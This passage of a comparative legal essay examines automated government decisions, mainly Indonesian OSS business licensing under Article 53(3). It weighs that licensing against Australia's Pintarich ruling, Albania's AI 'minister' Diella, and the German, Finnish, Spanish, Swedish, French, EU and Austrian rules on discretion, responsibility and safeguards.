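The Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) uses automation mainly to approve cases in which the applicant meets every condition, and passes unusual or complex cases to staff, according to its *När välfärden blir digital* (2026). Article 53(3) makes a similar distinction. A Swedish inspectorate concluded in 2026 that the agency could automate more steps, but was limited by the design of the rules, a lack of reliable digital information and old IT systems. Politicians may expect more automation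 than the authorities can deliver, according to Försäkringskassan's summary of the inspectorate's report.

Rules and data therefore seem to matter more than how advanced the software is. This is a problem for Indonesian licensing, where the rules overlap a great deal. Panjaitan's example is investment in natural resources, which involves separate statutes on land, forestry, the environment and regional government, as well as regulations at four levels. Such licences are probably more like a complicated tax return than a seafarer's pension.

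### Waiting times and bribery under OSS

Article 53(3) has applied since November 2020, so OSS should by now provide some test of these arguments. In late 2025 Ichsan Zulkarnaen, an official at the coordinating ministry for economic affairs, told the news agency ANTARA that issuing licences had caused delays under the 2021 licensing regulation. The regulation that replaced it in 2025 sets stricter service standards and gradually introduces deemed approval, which treats an application as approved if nobody processes it in time.

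A rule about officials who don't answer would be mostly unnecessary if the system granted complete applications by itself, so the new rule suggests that officials were still handling a significant share of licences five years after the law had allowed the system to decide. OSS may still have shortened waiting times, since the earlier procedure may have been even slower. Testing this would require comparing the same type of licence before and after the change, counting from the day the company began collecting its documents. Counting from the complete application could show a large improvement even if the company had spent months obtaining its fire-safety certificate.

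Yorman and Wahab conclude in *Akuntabilitas Algoritmik dalam Penyelenggaraan Pelayanan Publik Digital melalui GovTech Indonesia* (2026) that integrated digital services have made Indonesian public services faster. They studied GovTech, the programme that connects government services across agencies, rather than OSS in particular. Their figures are a national e-government score of 3.12 out of 5 for 2024 and Indonesia's rise from 77th to 64th place in a United Nations ranking, neither of which measures waiting times. They also warn that because agencies reuse each other's data, a mistake in one agency's database can harm someone applying to another, and it may be unclear who is responsible.

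There is less evidence about bribery. Panjaitan's claim that automatic approval reduces corruption is a prediction, because he compares two legal procedures, not the payments that applicants made before and after 2020. The prediction is plausible for complete applications, since an official who never sees the file can't hold it back.

### Where the bribes might go

Critics can object that automation only moves the corruption. The warehouse company still needs a fire-safety certificate, and whoever issues it could now ask for the bribe that used to go to the licensing official. A 2021 regulation also requires any business that affects the environment to have an impact assessment, a management and monitoring plan or a declaration that it will manage the effects itself. If an official must approve one of these first, that official could ask for a bribe too, because the licensing system automates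 only the last step.

Someone could also bribe an administrator to edit the list of requirements or mark a document as verified. Puspitasari and Wiryantiningsih note that automation may prevent conflicts of interest, but that a system could also learn them from past decisions or have them programmed in. Coglianese and Lai maintain that algorithms themselves pose no risk of corruption as long as their operators act responsibly and the government actively supervises them. That is true, but someone who worries about corrupt administrators doubts that these conditions will be met.

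Later inspections give officials another opportunity to demand bribes. Zulkarnaen describes the 2025 reform as "trust but verify", with stronger supervision of businesses. An inspector who threatens to close a working warehouse, with goods inside and staff on the payroll, may be able to demand more than an official who could only delay its opening.

Defenders can reasonably reply that before the reform, the company might have had to pay both the fire inspector and the licensing official, so removing one of them is still an improvement unless the other raises the price. Far fewer people can edit a national system than can delay a file in a local office, and the system can record every change they make. An immigration analyst told Panjaitan that a central database open to the public makes decisions easier to monitor. But the record of changes is useful only if someone outside the licensing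 office reads it, and a corrupt change to the requirements could benefit hundreds of companies at once. The anti-corruption argument is therefore more convincing for a requirement such as business registration, which the system can check against another agency's register, than for a certificate that depends on one local inspector's word.

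## The case that a competent official must decide

Several Indonesian lawyers argue that a computer system cannot make a government decision, however accurate it is. Their objection concerns who may hold public power, so evidence about speed and error rates does not answer it.

### Who can hold public power

Aditya and Al-Fatih start from the idea of a legal subject, meaning anyone or anything that can have rights and duties. Following a textbook by Rachmadi Usman, they count human beings and legal entities, such as companies, as legal subjects. Only a legal subject can perform a legal act, and granting a licence is a legal act. An electronic system has no rights or duties, so it cannot grant a licence. Aditya and Al-Fatih therefore find a defect of substance in Article 53(3), because under that article the system establishes the decision.

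Usman's book is about the law of persons and families, but the Government Administration Law supports a similar argument. It defines power as the right of government bodies, officials and other organs of the state to make decisions. The text compiled by Norvitasari and colleagues gives three ways to obtain that right: an original grant in the constitution or a statute (*atribusi*), a delegation from another authority, or a mandate from a superior. In every case the recipient must be a government body or an official. The legislature left these articles unchanged in 2020, when it could have added a route for electronic systems.

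Wicaksono, Hantoro and Kurniawan asked in Jurnal RechtsVinding in 2021 who operates the system. If an algorithm runs by itself, can the law equate it with the competent official? If staff operate it, what authority do they have to produce a result that counts as the official's decision? A mandate may give staff that authority. It lets a subordinate carry out routine tasks in a superior's name, while the superior remains responsible. A clerk who processes applications through the licensing system could hold one. But a technician who only maintains the servers makes no decisions, and if the system needs no operator, nobody can receive a mandate.

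Aditya and Al-Fatih conclude that humans must control these decisions and that the system should only assist them. They also mention sabotage and malware, and note that the government has not yet dared to introduce electronic voting. The security argument is weaker than the legal one, because an official who reads the file on a compromised portal sees the same false data as the system. Voting is also a special case, because nobody can trace a secret ballot back to the voter, whereas an inspector can check a licence against the documents behind it.

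They also do not make clear whether control means that an official approves each decision or that a team supervises the system and stops it when something goes wrong. Their description of the system as a tool suggests that an official should approve each decision, which would leave Article 53(3) with no purpose.

Defenders of the article can reply that attribution makes the decision the authority's own, so the system is only the means and need not be a legal subject. A company cannot think or sign its name either, and the law treats the acts of its staff as its own. Critics may answer that the staff at least did something, but Indonesian law already attributes decisions to authorities that did nothing, through deemed approval. Aditya and Al-Fatih accept that rule in principle, although they want the State Administrative Court to confirm each approval. If a legislature can treat silence as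 a decision, it can presumably treat a system's output as one too.

The legal-subject argument is therefore mainly an objection to the wording. If Article 53(3) said that the authority establishes the decision by means of the system, much of the argument would no longer apply. The Constitutional Court has not settled the matter. In case 10/PUU-XX/2022, it held that the petitioners challenging the amended Article 53 had no standing. It added that the case was also premature, because it had already declared the whole Job Creation Law conditionally unconstitutional.

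### Articles written for an official

Article 8 of the Government Administration Law requires the competent body or official to make every decision, and Article 50 requires them to examine the applicant's documents before deciding. Under Article 56, the consequence of failing to meet the validity conditions in Article 52 depends on the condition. A decision made without a competent official is invalid (*tidak sah*), while one with a defect of procedure or content is void or voidable.

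Article 53(3) attributes the decision to a "body or official", which satisfies Article 8 fairly easily. Article 52 is slightly harder to satisfy because it mentions only an official, but a court would probably give this difference little weight because Article 8 mentions both.

The conflict with Article 50 is more serious. Article 53(3) attributes the decision to the authority, but does not provide that the authority has examined the documents. A strict court could therefore annul the warehouse licence for a procedural defect, even though it came from the right authority. The natural answer is that the system's check replaces the official's examination, because otherwise no application could go through under Article 53(3), which is also the later and more specific rule. This is convincing if the system checks the fire-safety certificate against the issuer's register, but not if it only records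 that the applicant has uploaded a file.

Other duties in the law also assume that a person decides. Article 42 forbids officials to establish a decision if they have a conflict of interest, and Article 43 gives examples such as business interests and family ties. Article 45 allows the annulment of a decision that results from such a conflict. Suppose the official who maintains the system's list of requirements removes the fire-safety certificate because a brother's company does not have one. The brother's company then gets its licence, but the official has not personally established any decision, so the ban in Article 42 does not clearly apply. (Other rules, including criminal law, might.)

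This is a better argument for a competent official than the one about legal subjects. Indonesian law controls public power largely by imposing duties on the people who use it, and Article 53(3) leaves nobody to perform some of those duties. But the argument does not prove that an official must approve every licence, because the legislature could instead extend the duties to the people who write and maintain the system's requirements.

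### *Pintarich* and the mental process

Courts elsewhere have had to rule on whether a decision requires human thought. The leading Australian case is the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest.

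Ian Celantano, the officer in charge of the request, spoke to both men and then typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The resulting letter bore a deputy commissioner's printed name. It contained an agreement to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. He later testified that he had made no decision about the interest, and could not explain how the letter came to mention it. He had legal authority to waive the whole amount, but believed he needed a more senior officer's approval.

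Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2016 the tax office decided to waive only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not decide again.

Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against Pintarich. They agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about giving Pintarich time to pay, but not about the interest. The two judges accepted that people might see the result as unfair, and said such a situation was unlikely to arise very often.

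Their test came from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. The tribunal member in that case had undoubtedly reached a conclusion, and the dispute was about when it became final. Justice Kerr, who dissented, accepted the test as a description of how people usually make decisions, but did not think it could settle a case about a computer-generated letter. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice, and whether the outside world would understand the letter as a decision. He saw no difference between this case and one in which Celantano had dictated a letter, received an incorrect version from the typist and signed it without checking.

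Kerr also wrote that the expectation of a human mental process may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He worried that an authority could disown its letters by pointing to what an officer had been thinking. The bank might suffer too, since it had lent money relying on the letter.

In *Pintarich*, an officer was dealing with the matter and the computer supplied words he had not intended, so the case did not involve an automated decision in the strict sense. The majority did not have to consider a system that decides alone, and they conceded that their general description of a decision might not suit every issue. But if a court applied the test to such a system without special legislation, the output would not be a decision, because nobody would have reached a conclusion about the case.

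The ruling weakens the argument that requiring an official to decide protects citizens, because the requirement of a mental process meant that the tax office was not bound by its own letter. The Indonesian argument could have the same effect. A company might open its warehouse with a licence from OSS and learn years later that the licence had never been valid. Anyone who argues that an official must decide to protect citizens needs a further rule for people who relied on the system's output in good faith.

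On 17 October 2018 the High Court refused Pintarich permission to appeal because his case had insufficient prospects of success, according to *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018). The refusal left the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. Lian reported in the trade publication Accountants Daily that Senator Eric Abetz had questioned the tax commissioners about the case in parliament. A senior tax officer described the refusal to waive the interest as a bad look, and *‘It is a bad look’*, an article in a tax journal, makes the same criticism.

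No later ruling or statute appears to have replaced the test. Australia's parliament has instead passed separate provisions for particular systems, several of them before *Pintarich*. Kerr cited a 2011 provision on business name registration that lets a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own.

### Deeming clauses

A provision that requires courts to treat one thing as if it were another is often called a deeming clause. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs under the minister's control to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the minister's. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 instead allows a computer to make a decision for the secretary of state, as an officer may, if an officer is responsible for operating the computer. German and Spanish law also allow administrative acts without a signature,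 each under its own conditions.

| | Indonesia: Article 53(3) | Australia: section 495A | UK: section 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the decision becomes the authority's | The system establishes it as a decision of the competent body or official | The law treats the minister as having made it | A computer may make it in place of an officer |
| Person connected with the system | None | The minister, who arranges for the program's use and controls it | The officer, or in some cases the contractor, responsible for the computer's operation |
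| Decisions covered | Applications that meet all requirements in the system | Decisions under designated parts of migration law | Decisions under listed social security legislation |

The Australian and British provisions cover more kinds of decision than Indonesia's Article 53(3), and their wording does not exclude refusals. They also connect the system to a person, whereas Article 53(3) attributes the decision to the competent authority, which may have no role in running the system. If a mayor has the power to license a warehouse but a ministry runs the portal, the licences count as the mayor's decisions even though the mayor cannot change the requirements.

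Section 495A also treats the minister as having done anything related to the decision that the program did. If a statute requires the minister to be satisfied that an applicant meets a condition, this wording should help supply the mental step missing in *Pintarich*. Article 53(3) attributes only the decision, so the question about examining documents under Article 50 remains open.

Indonesia could adopt both ideas without requiring an official to read every file. The law could require the competent authority to approve the system before its first decision, name an officer responsible for its operation, and state that the system's check counts as the authority's examination. Aditya and Al-Fatih might still object, but a person would have the power to exercise the control they ask for.

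### Validity and responsibility

A decision can validly belong to an authority even when no one knows who was responsible for getting it right. Langer (2024), in *Decision-making power and responsibility in an automated administration*, recognises that AI could make public administration more accurate and efficient, but treats power and responsibility as a separate legal question.

Indonesian law links responsibility to power. Under Article 12, the body or official that receives power by an original grant is also responsible for it. A delegation transfers responsibility to the recipient, while under a mandate it stays with the superior. If Article 53(3) makes a licence the act of the competent authority, the most natural reading is that the authority is also responsible for the licence, and so could not defend itself by blaming the computer.

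The mandate is the closest comparison, because the superior remains responsible for a subordinate's work. However, the superior also chooses the subordinate and can withdraw the mandate. Article 53(3) gives the competent official neither power over the system, so the official might be responsible for errors without being able to prevent them.

The law treats a system's decision as the authority's own, but this also does little to show who inside the authority is responsible. An official who grants a licence without opening the file has neglected the duty to examine it. When a system grants the licence without a fire-safety certificate, the fault may lie with the person who wrote the requirements, the contractor who programmed them or the manager who never tested the form. Past failures of automated systems give a better idea of who pays or loses a job.

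A signature would not necessarily solve this. Celantano was a named officer with full authority over Pintarich's request, and he still sent a letter that he had not read. Requiring a competent official to decide makes it easier to identify who should have checked a decision, but does not ensure that the official checks it.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania seemed to go further than Indonesia in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system named Diella as a cabinet minister. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. Its new task was to oversee all public procurement, and Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times (2025).

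DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the president's decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella as a member. The decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". According to DW, Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, a note by the American law firm Akin Gump, adds that ministers must be citizens, over 18 and mentally competent, and describes the appointment as symbolic.

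*AI and Human Rights* (2025), by the Albanian civil society organisations AHC and SCIDEV, lists Diella among several AI projects that the government introduced without a clear legal basis or a comprehensive risk assessment. Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reported that the opposition Democratic Party had announced it would take the decree to the Constitutional Court, but no ruling appears to have followed.

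So far the Albanian case supports the legal-subject argument more than it challenges it. Albania's constitution reserves the office of minister for people, so the country did not give a minister's powers to a system, and the decree put a person in charge. People with complaints have also directed them at a person or an institution. The actor Anila Bisha took the government to court over the use of her face and voice for the avatar, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for 'AI minister'* (2026). According to DW, the government replied that her claim had no basis and that the court would decide.

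Diella still had the title in November 2026, when 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* described a video message in which the "virtual minister" presented a new model for centralised procurement. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said at the launch that technology would support every stage but people would still make the decisions. He also said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. More than a year after the announcement, the system that was supposed to make tenders incorruptible did not yet exist, and the plan was for it to support human decisions.

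The plan would still give Diella considerable influence. Rama expects it to collect information about each bidder from more than 40 public registers, and to oversee the technical specifications, the budget ceilings and the evaluation of bids. An official who signs the contract may depend heavily on that work. If the system wrongly ranks a company second, the company can presumably challenge the official's decision. But the decree makes the prime minister responsible for the system, and his own government awards the contracts.

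## The case for automation only where the law leaves no discretion

Many European lawyers accept an automated decision only if a statute authorises it, the rule leaves the authority no discretion, and the person affected has safeguards such as human review. On this view, a system could license the warehouse if the law required only a business registration, a location and a valid fire-safety certificate, but not if the authority had to weigh the company's plans against the neighbours' interest in a quiet street.

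Germany and Finland have put versions of this position into their general administrative law. Spain, France and Sweden also have rules on automated decisions, but those rules depend little on whether a decision involves discretion.

### Choosing for everyone in advance

If the law gives every parent of a newborn child the same benefit, the legislature has already made the choice. An official who approves the payment can only apply the law correctly or incorrectly, so a program that pays the benefit takes no choice away from anyone. But if the law says that a tax office "may" waive interest, the legislature has left the choice to the tax office. A programmer who replaced that discretion with an income limit would be making the choice for every taxpayer before anyone had read their requests.

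In 2015, before Germany had a general rule on automated decisions, an advisory board at the German interior ministry said in an opinion that an authority could not automate an act that involved discretion. The board also said that, in a fully automated procedure, the authority had to make sure that all the facts behind the decision were known and unambiguous. *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagstiftning om automatiserat beslutsfattande*, the Finnish government bill that led to the 2023 reform, summarises the opinion.

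This position answers part of the Indonesian objection that a system cannot hold public power, because a system holds little power when a statute both authorises it and settles the result.

Supporters of wider automation can reply that authorities often use their discretion in advance, by writing guidelines for their staff. An official may apply a guideline that limits waivers to people on low incomes as mechanically as a program would. But the official can usually depart from the guideline in an unusual case, whereas a program can handle a case differently only if someone foresaw that kind of case.

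### Germany's general rule and its exceptions

Ludwigs and Velling note that Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act has applied since 1 January 2017. Under the text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic equipment if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). A margin of assessment is an area in which the courts largely accept the authority's own evaluation, such as an examiner's mark.

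An authority also needs a provision for its own field, because section 35a does not authorise any particular automated decision. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* reproduces the provision for broadcasting fees, which lets the regional broadcasters automate their fee notices and repeats the condition about discretion. This is an easy case, because every household owes the same fee.

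Tax and social security have separate rules. *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* (Birner, 2023) analyses them together with section 35a. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, tax offices may assess a tax by automation alone unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Section 31a of Social Code Book X uses the same test for social benefits. Both provisions depend on whether the individual case needs an official, and neither mentions discretion. Section 35a depends instead on the kind of rule the authority is applying.

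The Fiscal Code even allows limited discretion in automated assessments. A tax office may attach conditions to an automated assessment if a general instruction requires them for that type of case. Senior officials then make the choice once, in the instruction, and the program applies it.

Section 155(4) also deals with the problem that defeated Joseph Pintarich in Australia. It provides that the authority's decision is complete when automated processing ends, so a taxpayer does not have to prove that anybody reached a conclusion.

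German law normally requires a written decision to carry the signature or name of a responsible official. Section 37(5) of the Administrative Procedure Act allows both to be omitted if the authority issued the decision with the help of automatic equipment. The recipient must still be able to tell which authority issued the decision. Ludwigs and Velling describe similar exceptions to the duties to hear the person affected and to give reasons.

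These exceptions are older than section 35a, and were easier to justify when an official had decided the case and a computer only printed the letter. With a fully automated decision, a person might receive a letter that names no official and gives few reasons, without having been asked for their views. Allowing automation only where the law leaves no discretion reduces the harm, because the person can at least check the facts against a fixed rule.

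### Facts that still need judgement

A rule can leave the authority no choice and still be hard to apply. Suppose a city must give a parking permit to anyone who lives in a certain street. A nurse sleeps there four nights a week, but the population register lists her at her parents' address. The city has no discretion, because she either lives in the street or does not, but someone still has to decide what "lives" means for a person with two homes. A system that consults the register will always refuse her. The refusal may be correct, but the system bases it on her registered address without assessing whether she lives in the street.

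Under German law, a decision can require judgement even when the authority has no discretion. A trader whom the authorities find unreliable, for example, can lose the right to run a business. The courts review that finding in full, so the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, and section 35a would not prevent a statute from letting an automated system make the finding. But deciding whether someone is reliable means weighing their debts, convictions and recent conduct. The condition in section 35a concerns how much freedom an authority has from the courts, which is a poor guide to how difficult its decision is.

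Section 24(1) of the same act partly makes up for this. It requires an authority that uses automatic equipment to consider facts supplied by the person concerned if they matter to the case and the automated procedure would not have found them. If the nurse wrote to the city about her two homes, the city would have to consider her letter even if the form had no field for that information. A bill published by Landtag Baden-Württemberg, which would copy the section into state law, gives its wording.

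German tax returns have a field where taxpayers can explain why an official should look at their return. An entry there is a reason to take the case out of automatic processing. This helps people who know their situation is unusual. But someone who assumes the form asks for everything relevant will leave the field empty, and the system will treat the return as ordinary.

Indonesia's Article 53(3) contains no equivalent provision. Only facts that correspond to a requirement in the system count, so a company with a valid certificate in the wrong format has nowhere to explain the problem.

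### Finland's constitutional objection

Finnish authorities had automated decisions for years without a general law on the subject. In 2018 and 2019 the government sent parliament four bills that would have authorised such decisions in particular fields, including immigration and patient insurance. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which examines bills in place of a constitutional court, found the limits in all four too imprecise.

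Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (2019), the committee's opinion on the second immigration bill, explains the problem in most detail. The bill let the Finnish Immigration Service automate any decision it could lawfully make without hearing the applicant. The government's explanatory notes gave granting citizenship as an example and said that a person would take over whenever a case needed an overall assessment, for example of whether the applicant had enough to live on. The committee objected that this limit appeared only in the notes, not in the law.

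It held that automation does not suit decisions that require broad discretion. The Immigration Service could automate decisions that granted a request and concerned no other party. It could automate other decisions only if the law listed the situations in which the service had no discretion.

The committee's other objection was to how the bill assigned responsibility. Section 118 of the Finnish constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts, and anyone harmed by an unlawful act can demand punishment and compensation. To comply, the bill made the director-general of the Immigration Service responsible for every automated decision. The committee called this arrangement artificial and a sham. The director-general would not control individual decisions, so it was unclear which acts he or she could answer for in practice. The wording also suggested that nobody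 else in the agency was liable.

Much the same criticism applies to the position of the competent official under Article 53(3). The Finnish committee required close supervision of the procedure and a form of liability that matched what officials actually did, but it did not conclude that an official must approve every decision. It also told the government to stop proposing rules for individual fields and to prepare a general law.

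### The Finnish reform of 2023

Finland's parliament adopted that law in February 2023, and it took effect on 1 May. Finlands riksdag's *Riksdagens svar RSv 303/2022 rd* (2022) contains the official Swedish text. Under section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a decision only if nothing in the matter requires case-by-case assessment or an official has already assessed whatever does. The system must follow rules that a person wrote in advance based on the applicable law.

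The Finnish test is looser than a ban on discretion. According to the Finnish government, an authority can identify typical cases that it always decides in the same way, even under a statute that leaves much open to interpretation, such as the law on damages. It can also set thresholds, such as always treating income above a certain amount as meeting a legal criterion. A strict supporter of the no-discretion rule would object that the authority is choosing for everyone in advance. Finnish law allows this but requires the authority to justify the choice in writing.

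Mixed procedures are also possible. An official could inspect the drainage at the warehouse site and enter "adequate", and the system could then check the remaining requirements and issue the licence. Finnish law still counts this as an automated decision. It also counts a decision as automated if an official approves the result without reviewing its content, so an authority can't avoid the law by adding such an approval.

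This seems to solve the problem of facts better than Germany's approach does, because an authority has to ask whether any part of the case needs judgement and give that part to a person. But the authority itself decides in advance what needs judgement, and it may be too optimistic about its own rules.

According to the government bill, the requirement that a person write the rules excludes machine learning. In a 2020 justice ministry consultation, many respondents welcomed leaving AI out, at least at first. Others thought this was too narrow and wanted a law that applied regardless of the technology used.

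People are held responsible for the work they do on the system. The authority must make one person responsible for quality assurance and one for quality control and errors, and record how it has divided the tasks. Someone must also check that the documents describing the rules are lawful and approve them in their own name. Criminal liability for officials extends to other public employees who do this work. If an error could affect the outcome of cases, the authority must correct the procedure without delay and record the consequences. In Indonesia, nobody has such a duty when a fault in OSS produces defective licences.

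Before automated decision-making starts, the authority must also make a deployment decision that states the legal grounds, the documents it is based on, the planned starting date and who made it. The authority must publish this decision on its website. Each automated decision must state that it was automated and where to find the deployment decision. For at least five years, the authority must be able to show which rules the system applied in a given case and at which stages a person took part.

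An individual who disagrees with an automated decision can request rectification free of charge, and a person must handle the request. The authority does not have to offer this if it gave the applicant everything they asked for and no other party was involved. Companies do not have this guarantee, though they keep the ordinary remedies.

### Deployment decisions in practice

Finland's State Treasury made one of these deployment decisions on 8 June 2026. According to Statskontoret's *Införande av automatiserat beslutsförfarande vid skadeersättningar som grundar sig på statens skadeståndsansvar* (2026), the agency handles about 1,600 claims a year for damage caused by the state. About 700 of these concern losses caused by public guardians, who manage the affairs of people unable to do so themselves. The State Treasury holds that clear and simple compensation claims generally need no case-by-case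 assessment.

Other authorities automate no more than the law allows, and some automate less. Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions, although the law would allow it to automate fixed penalties that require no assessment. The transport agency, Traficom, passes a matter to an official if anything in it needs separate investigation. At the patent and registration office, PRH, some systems only draft a decision for an officer, and the office treats these systems as decision support.

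The University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens* is more critical. Riikka Koulu, a law professor, and Terhi Esko, a researcher with a background in sociology, read all the statements that organisations submitted during the drafting of the law. They found that the reform mainly secured the automation authorities already had, and that the perspective of ordinary citizens was missing. People who receive automated decisions become quality controllers, because they have to notice mistakes and complain. For example, requesting rectification is free, but a person has to suspect an error first.

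### Spain's named bodies and electronic seals

Spanish law mostly deals with who runs the system. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 requires an authority to determine in advance which body is responsible for specifying, programming, maintaining, supervising and checking the quality of the system and, where appropriate, for auditing it and its source code. The authority must also name the body that will answer legal challenges.

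This would help with licences that an Indonesian ministry's portal issues in a mayor's name. The ministry could be responsible for the program and the mayor for challenges, or the ministry for both. Either way, a company and its neighbours would know whom to approach about a faulty requirement before the portal issued its first licence.

Article 42 replaces the official's signature with an electronic seal or a secure verification code. A seal works like an electronic signature, but its certificate belongs to an institution instead of a person. A verification code is a string of characters printed on the document, which anyone can enter on the authority's website to compare the document with the original. The preamble to *Instrucción reguladora del uso del sistema de actuación administrativa automatizada* (Autoridad Portuaria de Barcelona, 2023), the port of Barcelona's rules for its own automated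 procedures, describes electronic signatures as guaranteeing responsibility, security, accessibility and integrity. A seal supports integrity because it reveals later changes to the document. It identifies an institution but not the people who wrote the rules, so it depends on Article 41 for responsibility.

Article 41 does not exclude discretionary decisions or require a separate statute for each field. For national authorities, a 2021 royal decree adds that the competent body must authorise the automation in a published resolution. A Spanish authority could therefore try to automate a decision that German law would reserve for an official.

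So far there has been little reason to find out whether it could. Spanish authorities have mainly automated simple tasks of little legal importance, such as issuing receipts for documents, checking data in applications and publishing notices, according to Cerrillo and Velasco (2025). But *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente*, a textbook chapter by Cerrillo Martínez (2026), also treats the use of AI as a form of automated administrative action, so the question may soon arise in practice.

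### Sweden's single word

Section 28 of the Swedish Administrative Procedure Act, *Förvaltningslag* (Svensk författningssamling, 2017), allows one official, several officials together or an automated process to make a decision. The rule on automation consists of the word *automatiserat*. The law sets no condition about discretion or technology, and does not require a published decision before an authority starts using a system. It has applied since July 2018, but not to municipal decisions for which residents have a special form of legality review.

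The law's general duties apply to automated decisions. An authority must investigate each matter as far as its nature requires, give reasons for decisions that have a significant effect on someone, and correct obvious errors if it can do so quickly and without harming a party. People can appeal to a court within three weeks. According to the Finnish bill, Swedish governments have argued that these ordinary guarantees are sufficient safeguards for automated decisions.

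Some of the guarantees fit automated decisions poorly. Section 31 requires a record of who made each decision, which is hard to complete when no person made it. An authority can withdraw a favourable decision only if it reserved the right to do so, if there are urgent safety reasons, or if the party gave false or misleading information. Suppose a programming error led a Swedish system to license a warehouse that had no fire-safety certificate. The authority could probably withdraw the licence on safety grounds, but if the missing document were a business registration, the company might keep its licence.

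The Swedish National Audit Office examined automated decisions at the tax, transport and social insurance agencies in 2020. It recommended that authorities check more carefully whether the decisions were correct, document the automation and clarify who was responsible. Finland later made similar measures compulsory.

Even so, Swedish practice looks similar to the Finnish rule, since the Social Insurance Agency leaves unusual cases to staff and authorities do not let AI decide alone. If its authorities are cautious, a legislature may therefore not need to prohibit automated discretion. This is less reassuring where authorities are under pressure to show faster licensing.

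### France and systems that change their own rules

France amended its data protection law in 2018 to let authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged the change before the Constitutional Council, which rules on whether statutes are constitutional. They argued that authorities would give up their power to apply the law if an algorithm could develop its own rules.

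In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the amendment because the authority defines the rules and criteria in advance. The Council also relied on several safeguards. A decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If the authority must keep those features secret, it cannot rely on the algorithm alone. It cannot use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, and a person must take part in deciding any administrative appeal.

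The Council also held that the authority must understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain in detail to the person affected how it handled their case. An authority therefore cannot rely solely on a system that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

This is narrower than a ban on machine learning, although lawyers sometimes describe it as one. A system that learned from past applications and then stopped learning would apply a fixed pattern, and an authority could test and approve each new version. The duty to explain is probably the greater obstacle, since a learned pattern may not show which condition an applicant failed.

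Article L311-3-1 of the French code on relations between the public and the administration, added in 2016, requires authorities to inform people about the automated processing. According to the Finnish bill, a decree of March 2017 specifies what an authority must explain. Anyone who asks can learn how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and their source, and, where possible, how much weight it gave each factor. The authority has to explain only the individual decision, not how the whole system works.

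### Article 22 of the GDPR

All five countries are also subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a parking permit or granting a student loan has legal effects, so the article covers most automated government decisions about individuals. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to this article.

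Article 22(2)(b) makes an exception for decisions that EU or national law authorises, as long as that law also protects the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. The regulation's preamble lists suitable protections, including information, human intervention, a chance to give one's view, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision. Many European statutes on automated decisions have a similar structure because a government that wants to automate under this exception needs a legal provision with safeguards.

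The meaning of "solely" can be disputed. European data protection authorities have advised that an organisation cannot avoid the article by having someone routinely apply the system's output without any real influence on the result. The EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which concerned a credit score that lenders relied on heavily.

Article 22 does not mention discretion, so a national law could authorise highly discretionary automated decisions and still meet the exception if the safeguards were good enough. The article also protects only individuals, so the warehouse company could not rely on it. The Finnish committee concluded that a regulation written to protect personal data was not a sufficient basis for automated government decisions, because it does not cover good administration or officials' liability.

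Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 gives individuals a comparable right to object to decisions based solely on automated processing. That right doesn't cover companies either, and most of the applicants discussed in connection with Article 53(3) are businesses.

### Proposals and amendments since 2025

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are lawful. The exception for decisions authorised by law would remain, so the change would matter more to companies than to authorities. In October 2026 Rijo still described the article as a restriction.

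Austria has gone further. Its procedural law required a person to approve every decision unless a special statute provided otherwise, as one did for automated tax decisions. On 23 September 2026 the lower house of parliament voted for a new section 18a, which lets authorities issue written decisions entirely automatically, using fixed rules or AI. The state secretary for digitalisation gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. The three governing parties voted for the bill, and the Freedom Party and the Greens voted against it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*). The upper house still had to approve it, which observers considered a formality.

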